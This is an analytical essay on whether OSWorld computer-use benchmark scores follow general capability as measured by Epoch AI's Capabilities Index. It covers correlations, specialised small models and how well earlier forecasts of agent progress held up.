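The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

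σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a rate between 0 and 1. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

ECI values are estimates with some uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The index is also calculated partly from OSWorld scores, which accounts for a small part of any correlation between the two.

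### Twelve models on the verified list

Twelve models have both an ECI in Epoch AI's September 2026 data and a verified OSWorld score from Yutori with 100 steps, no accessibility tree and no coding actions.

| Model | Release date | ECI | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.6 | 83.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 Jul 2026 | 154.3 | 80.7% |
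| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 Feb 2026 | 152.2 | 72.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2 Jun 2026 | 148.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 Jun 2026 | 147.8 | 75.2% |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 146.9 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 142.3 | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 141.8 | 35.6% |

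A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Σd² is 40 and n is 12, which gives 0.86. Removing o3 raises the correlation only to 0.87 because o3 is just three places out of order, even though its score is far too low for its ECI. MiniMax M3 is four places out of order.

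The correlation of 0.86 between ECI and OSWorld is higher than the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks. But any two things that improve over time will correlate, and Epoch AI warns that sparse results spread over a long period push correlations up. Release date alone predicts the order of OSWorld scores better than ECI does, with a correlation of 0.97. After adjusting for release date, the correlation between ECI and OSWorld falls to 0.13, or 0.30 without o3. Those two figures are very uncertain because there are so few models, but they give little support to the idea that general capability drove the rise in these models' OSWorld scores.

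Three models in the middle of the table, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M3, have ECIs within one point of each other, but their scores are 23.0%, 62.9% and 75.2%. They came out over 14 months, and something that the index barely measures improved a great deal in that time. Special training is the obvious candidate, though better harnesses may also have contributed.

The result is different for models released close together. Five of the twelve came out in June and July 2026, and their OSWorld order matches their ECI order except that MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7 Plus swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match at least that well, so this is probably not luck, but five models is a small sample.

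### Seventeen models from six months

Self-reported scores allow a larger comparison over a shorter period, with all of the models released between February and early August 2026. Most of the scores come from a comparison table in Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), which doesn't list step budgets or harnesses. The scores below for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are from after Anthropic's harness repair.

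| Model | Release date (2026) | ECI | OSWorld-Verified (self-reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun | 162.5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul | 161.1 | 83.0% (reported by Moonshot AI) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr | 158.7 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 83.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul | 157.3 | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar | 156.5 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 Aug | 156.4 | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr | 155.9 | 82.8% |
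| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 Jun | 155.9 | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb | 155.0 | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb | 154.6 | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 154.4 | 78.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 Jul | 154.3 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul | 154.1 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 Feb | 152.2 | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 Mar | 149.3 | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 Jul | 145.2 | 74.0% |

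In this group, ECI and release date each correlate with OSWorld scores at 0.61. They hardly correlate with each other (0.08), because the companies released small and large models throughout the period. General capability and newness therefore seem to contribute separately to the scores. Among models with the same ECI, newer ones tend to score higher, perhaps because they had more computer-use training or because their developers tested them with better harnesses.

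Google's models show the second effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.2 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is from a more expensive line but has almost the same ECI, though a gap that small in score could be chance. Two months later, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 83.0% with no gain in ECI.

Scores on longer tasks seem to track general capability more closely. Yutori's comparison includes partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, the test of hour-long workflows, for eight of the seventeen models. Among those eight, ECI correlates with OSWorld 2.0 at 0.83 and with OSWorld-Verified at only 0.41. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified, but their partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are 33.8% and 62.6%. One reason may be that the top models have little room left to improve on OSWorld-Verified, so small differences in harnesses or faulty tasks can change their order.

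### The general factor and the Claude factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

The first component captures about half of the variation. All its weights are positive, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of its weight include tests of science, mathematics and coding, but not OSWorld.

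OSWorld does appear in the second component, with a weight of 0.35:

| Benchmark | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| VPCT | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | −0.35 |

A high score on this component means a model is better at agent tasks, and worse at visual tests and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would predict. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

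VideoMME and VPCT have negative weights even though computer use depends on reading screenshots. General skill with images apparently did not make a model good at operating software.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are useful for checking this because both have an ECI of 150.0. Opus 4.5 scored higher in both harnesses that ran the two models, by 10.8 points in UiPath's agent and 3.4 in Agent S3. This lead is consistent with the second component, though it could partly reflect that Opus 4.5 is three months newer.

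The component is only borderline significant, though, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The analysis also dates from around the release of Gemini 3, so it leaves out the models of 2026. Claude no longer stands out in the table of seventeen models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.6 Flash score as well as Claude models with similar or higher ECIs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 still score lower than their ECIs would suggest. If other developers caught up by training for computer use, Claude's earlier lead came from Anthropic's priorities rather than anything peculiar to its models.

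### Small models with high scores

Holo3-35B-A3B is the clearest exception to the general pattern. It has 35 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion of them at a time, yet its verified score is 80.4%, averaged over two runs. LLM Reference, a model database, lists Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the model Holo3 started from. Epoch AI gives a hosted version of that Qwen model an ECI of 144.0, three points below o3.

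If OSWorld followed ECI exactly, the log-odds of a model's score would rise linearly with its ECI, by the index's formula. A line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 rises by 0.116 per ECI point and reaches 80.4% at an ECI of 159. That is 15 ECI points above Holo3's starting model, or about a year of progress in the best general models. A different pair of models would give a somewhat different line, but the gap would still be large.

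H Company's *Holo3* (2026) attributes the gain to a training loop that combines generated examples of navigating software, variations on those examples that prepare the model for unexpected situations, and reinforcement learning on filtered samples. Coding agents also built imitation business websites for the model to practise on, along with tasks and scripts to check them. The company reports that Holo3 locates items on the screen about as well as the Qwen models it started from. If so, most of the gain came from better decisions about what to do.

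Size added very little here. H Company reports 78.9% for a version with 122 billion parameters and 77.8% for the smaller one.

Some results suggest that Holo3's skill was narrow. H Company reports that the next version, Holo3.1, beat Holo3 by more than 25% in the company's own browser product, and that the 35-billion-parameter model's score on AndroidWorld rose from 67% to 79.3%. So despite scoring 80% on OSWorld, Holo3 still had much room to improve on phones and in a different harness.

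Yutori's 27-billion-parameter Navigator n2 has a self-reported score of 85.3%, about level with Claude Fable 5's self-reported 85.0%. Navigator n2 can write code and use a command line, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Yutori generated more than 10,000 training tasks across hundreds of applications in two months. Computer-use agents explored the software to find out what was possible, then tried to break each task's checker. The model learned first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. Once it could reliably do a task, the developers moved that task into the imitation stage and replaced it with a harder one.

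Navigator n2 also did well on long tasks and on macOS. Its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 65.2%, close to Fable 5's 66.1%, and it scored 83.1% on MacAgentBench, a set of macOS tasks across 25 applications. These results weaken the argument that long tasks need a very capable general model. But Yutori, which sells n2, ran the tests itself. It also hasn't named the model it started from, so outsiders can't tell how much general ability n2 had to begin with.

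### Strong general models with low scores

o3 is the opposite case. The line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 predicts a score of about 51% for a model with its ECI. It scored 23.0% alone and 51.0% with the pointing model Jedi. The exact match is luck, but it fits the earlier evidence that o3 could plan but not point.

A low score for a strong general model is therefore weak evidence that it can't use computers, especially when another company ran the test. The CUA-Gym and OS-Helix teams reported scores 15 points apart for the same untrained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger gap than most of those between the models in the table of seventeen.

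### Is it a general ability or a separate skill?

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI regards the Claude factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialised training environments as stronger evidence.

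An intermediate possibility is that general models already have most of the ability needed for computer use, and a modest amount of special training unlocks it. CUA-Gym comes closest to testing this, because it gave two Qwen3.5 models the same training. The larger model, whose ECI is about three points higher, led by 7.7 points on OSWorld before the training and by 10.5 points afterwards. It therefore gained at least as much as the smaller model, which should have caught up if the training supplied a separate skill.

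But Holo3, which apparently started from the smaller of those two models, scored 80.4%, while the larger one scored 72.6% after CUA-Gym's training. The amount or quality of special training therefore mattered more than a three-point difference in ECI.

The unlocking explanation also depends on the special training taking little effort. It does seem to take little compared with building a leading general model. CUA-Gym's smaller run took five days, and Yutori made its tasks in two months. But the gains may not carry over well to other platforms. Holo3 needed more special training for phones, and the leading general models still did much worse on iOS than on Linux in the OS-Omni tests.

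Computer-use scores probably reflect both general capability and specialized training. Specialized training determines how much of its general ability a model can use on a particular platform, and enough such training can let a small model score about as well as a large one on short desktop tasks. General ability matters more when the work is long or the software is new. A high OSWorld score is therefore poor evidence of general capability, and better general models won't automatically be better at computer use on platforms that developers have neglected.

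Epoch AI suggests distinguishing between the two worlds with a benchmark of unusual tasks that no model has trained on, then checking whether its scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. OS-Omni, which uses mostly new programs, is a partial attempt at such a test. The leading models do well on Linux and the web, which looks like general ability, but poorly on iOS, which looks like a lack of practice.

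## Can progress be forecast once the one-time gains are used up?

Further progress can't be forecast with much confidence. Forecasters predicted OSWorld's top scores fairly well up to a year ahead, but agents now have little room to improve on that test, and its successor has only a few months of results. Claude's verified scores follow an almost straight line in log-odds, but one harness repair and an assumption about faulty tasks are enough to turn that line into a slowdown or an acceleration.

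### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Made | Target date | Predicted score | Best verified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey (median) | About the end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | End of August 2025 | 65% | 60.8% |
| Metaculus (median) | June 2025 | End of 2025 | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Early 2026 | 80% | 80.4% |

The AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media, to predict AI progress in 2025. The best OSWorld score at the time was 24.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 60% and an outcome of 72.6%, corrected from 66.3%. That outcome matches Agent S3's score with ten attempts at each task. The best verified score that year with one attempt was 67.1%, so repeated attempts explain over 40% of the 12.6-point gap between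 the forecast and the outcome.

People who gave high forecasts tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that more researcher time would solve. People who gave low forecasts thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. The pessimists were right that o3 couldn't point accurately, but adding a small separate model largely fixed that.

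The participants' 80% intervals for OSWorld were about the right width. Of the 127 valid intervals, 85.8% contained the outcome, though Epoch AI may have calculated that share before the correction. By June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, with half the probability between 62.9% and 82.3%. The median was almost exactly right, but only 11 people had made a forecast.

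AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems overtake people at every task during 2027. It predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld for "mid 2025", which a co-author later said meant the end of August. Agents passed 65% about five weeks late, when Agent S3 scored 69.9% with ten attempts per task. This happened 184 days after the scenario was published instead of the predicted 150, so progress ran at about 82% of the predicted pace. With one attempt per task, agents did not pass 65% until December, so progress ran at 60% of the predicted pace.

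The forecast of 80% for early 2026 was more accurate. If "early" means by the end of April, Holo3 reached 80.4% with ten days to spare. But the scenario's 80% was for Agent-1, the leading company's general model, while Holo3 is a small model trained specially for computer use. Anthropic reported a score above 80% for a general model, Claude Opus 4.8, in late May. A forecast of the best score can therefore be met by a different kind of model than the forecaster had in mind.

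Early checks on the AI 2027 scenario gave misleading results in both directions. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* found a best OSWorld score of 45.2% and suggested that the whole timeline might run at half speed. A commenter guessed that OSWorld might saturate around 70% because its checkers relied on websites that kept changing. XLANG Lab repaired the test later that month, and the best score has since reached 90.2%.

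By October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) estimated that the scenario was only about a month behind schedule. Aaron Staley objected that *AI 2027* had referred to the original OSWorld, while the new scores came from the repaired version. GTA1 with GPT-5 scored 63.4% on the repaired test and, according to one comment's estimate, would have scored 55.6% on the original. The estimate apparently subtracts the 7.8 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained between versions. But Claude's gain was unusually large, since the six models with scores on both versions gained only 0.5 points on average.

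*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That figure combines measures as different as company revenue, computing power and coding skill. Computer use was closer to schedule than that average, at least if scores from repeated attempts count.

### METR's time horizon for computer use

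METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks progress with a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people. METR usually uses tasks from software and research. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the measure to OSWorld and eight other benchmarks.

The method assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall steadily each time a task doubles in length:

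ln(p/(1−p)) = β × log₂(h/t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how much harder longer tasks are. When t equals h, p is 50%.

For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it couldn't measure β. It assumed β was 0.6, the average on its software tasks, so each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It took task lengths from the original OSWorld study and divided them by 0.7236, the human success rate, to allow for tasks that people failed. It then searched for the horizon that would produce each model's actual score.

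The resulting horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions, which ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes. They were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes the same contrast. The best systems scored just over 40% on OSWorld's two-minute tasks, so a long horizon on software tasks didn't mean that AI could do every short task.

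METR suggested that poor tools might explain the short horizons, since OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks. o3's large gain from Jedi fits that explanation. METR also had only one benchmark in a domain with such short horizons, and said it couldn't tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

A rough version of the calculation suggests that computer-use agents kept improving. If every OSWorld task took 155 seconds, which is the median of 112 seconds after METR's correction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 35.6% would give a time horizon of about 78 seconds, and Claude Fable 5's 86.0% would give about 21 minutes. The horizon would have doubled four times in just over 15 months, which is close to the four-month doubling time that METR saw on software tasks in 2024. Computer use would then have improved about as fast as software without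 closing the gap between them.

These figures could be badly wrong, because OSWorld's tasks vary in length and METR warns of large errors for horizons far from a test's median. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updates the software series, in which the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons themselves differ in length.

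### A trend line through three Claude models

| Model | Release date | Verified score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 62.9% | 0.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 86.0% | 1.82 |

The log-odds rose by 0.157 a month between the first two models and by 0.155 a month between the last two, which looks like steady progress.

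But Anthropic's harness repair probably contributed to the last score. The repair raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 0.33 in log-odds and Claude Mythos Preview's by 0.40, each equal to between two and three months of progress at the trend's pace.

Faulty tasks push the other way. Replacing ln(p/(1−p)) with ln(p/(0.9−p)) allows for a maximum score of about 90%. The table shows the monthly pace under each assumption, using the smaller estimate for the repair:

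| Assumption | Feb to Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 to Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as published | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| Harness repair subtracted | 0.157 | 0.116 |
| Maximum score of 90% | 0.178 | 0.268 |
| Both adjustments | 0.178 | 0.172 |

The same three scores are consistent with steady progress, a slowdown of about a quarter, or a 50% acceleration. The 50% figure assumes a maximum score of 90%, but the maximum must be higher, since one agent has scored 90.2%. With a maximum of 95%, the acceleration falls to about 15%.

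The choice of models matters as much. Fable 5 belongs to a more expensive tier than the two Sonnets. Using the 81.2% that Anthropic reports for Claude Sonnet 5, which came out the same month, lowers the recent pace to 0.104. Also subtracting the harness repair lowers it to 0.068, less than half the earlier pace.

Adding models between the three makes the line less straight. The pace from one Claude release to the next ranged from about 0.09 a month (Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6) to 0.24 (Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5, which includes the repair). Scores can also vary by chance between runs. If each varies by 1.5 points, as Agent S3's did, the difference between the two paces in the first row has a margin of error of about 0.05.

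The method would also have failed a year earlier. The best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% around the end of that year. Continuing at the same rate in log-odds for another 12 months gives about 54%, but the actual best score was 72.6%. The extrapolation could not account for the separate pointing models, reasoning models and repeated attempts that arrived in 2025.

### Why the old test can't settle the matter

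If Fable 5's successors continued from 86.0% at 0.156 a month, they would score 94.0% by December 2026. At 0.068, the slowest of the paces above, they would score 90.2%. A score near 92% on 361 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so it would be hard to distinguish the two paces from a single run. Faulty tasks could hide the difference altogether.

Epoch AI concludes that saturating OSWorld would show only that an agent can do simple, realistic tasks in popular open-source applications on Linux. Its review cites Abhyankar and colleagues, who counted the minimum number of clicks, keyboard commands and text entries each task needs. The median task needs six of these actions. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20, and 5%, or about 18 tasks, need more than 50.

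METR's formula can help test how well scores on short tasks predict scores on long ones. OSWorld 2.0's median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 37 times the corrected length of an OSWorld task. If β is 0.6, a model's log-odds of success should be 3.13 lower on OSWorld 2.0 than on OSWorld.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Predicted completion on OSWorld 2.0 | Measured completion |
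|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 18.0% | 31.4% |

The prediction for Opus 4.8 is very close, but the other three show that this is partly luck. Opus 5's OSWorld-Verified score implies a horizon of 17 minutes, while its OSWorld 2.0 score implies about 39 minutes, even using the lower of its two published scores.

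### What OSWorld 2.0 adds

OSWorld 2.0 leaves much more room for improvement, but its history is too short and uneven to establish a trend. According to Yutori, the official leaderboard has not changed since 25 June 2026. Most later scores come from companies that used different releases or subsets of the benchmark, or different grading.

The scores of Google's Flash models show how misleading a short series can be. Yutori lists partial scores of 33.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 50.6% for 3.7 Flash and 59.0% for 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out on 21 July, and all three models were on the list by 3 September. A gain of 25 points every six weeks could not continue. Yutori lists the two later models with a tool that sends actions in batches but gives no tool setting for the first, so part of the rise may come from the tool and be another one-time gain.

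OpenAI's figures for the offline subset show slower progress. The partial score rose by about 0.18 a month in log-odds from GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6 Astra in September. That rate is close to the Claude trend on the old test, but it is based on two models released eight weeks apart.

### The case for continued growth

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years, even in domains where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes. If Fable 5's horizon is 21 minutes and horizons double every four months, they will reach eight hours around the end of 2027, or in early 2029 if they double every seven months. METR also cautions that an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work for a new hire or outside contractor than for an employee who knows the job well.

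The record gives this view some support. Forecasters who treated OSWorld as a set of engineering problems were closer to the outcome than those who expected poor visual skills to hold agents back. Developers kept finding fixes for different obstacles, so scores continued to rise after any one gain was used up. They may find similar fixes for common failures on long tasks, such as losing track of finished work or stopping too early.

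Video game results also suggest progress outside office software. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps and months of play. In June, Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The games and probably the harnesses differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but both runs were far longer than anything in OSWorld.

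### The case for a slowdown

AI Futures Project expects training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI takes over enough of the research to compensate. Adjusting for this, it places the scenario's rapid final phase between mid-2028 and mid-2030, rather than between late 2027 and mid-2029. The argument is about AI in general. The slowdown would affect computer use most if further gains depend on stronger underlying models, and least if cheap specialized training, like Holo3's, can still add a great deal.

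Progress may be slower on real work than on benchmarks because, according to METR, benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on with reinforcement learning. This is already less true of hour-long workflows. METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks where progress is about to happen, so the published trends may leave out slower domains.

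A forecast for one real task is more cautious than the benchmark trends. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* considers when AI could move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, transferred some of the text to Substack but had serious trouble with the footnotes. The forecast is a 10% chance that AI will manage the whole task by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The task is simple for a person, but one misplaced footnote spoils the result, whereas failing one task hardly changes a benchmark average.

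### What would favour each view

The most useful evidence would be scores from a series of new models on one fixed release of OSWorld 2.0, with the same harness and step limit. Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the workflows in summer 2026. If the log-odds of completion rise by 0.156 a month, the best model should complete about 75% a year later. At half that pace, it should complete about 54%. With 108 workflows, the margin of error is 8 or 9 points, so this test, unlike the old one, could distinguish between the two forecasts.

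Rising partial scores could mislead if the share of finished workflows stays flat. Agents would be getting further without becoming able to complete the work, which would suggest a slowdown. Gains that disappear when someone reruns the older model in the newer harness would also suggest one.

Scores on unfamiliar platforms offer another check. If agents improve on iOS and macOS without special training for those systems, general progress is carrying over and should continue to do so. If scores there rise only after developers build new practice environments, further gains will depend on how many platforms developers choose to cover.

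Better analysis of existing results would also help. METR puts success rates for individual OSWorld tasks at the top of its list of possible future experiments, because they would show how strongly failure depends on task length. Matching XLANG Lab's published trajectories with human times would allow researchers to measure β instead of assuming it is 0.6. Over five doublings, a small error in β changes the prediction considerably. At 0.5, Opus 4.8's predicted completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 would be 27%, compared with 18% at 0.6.
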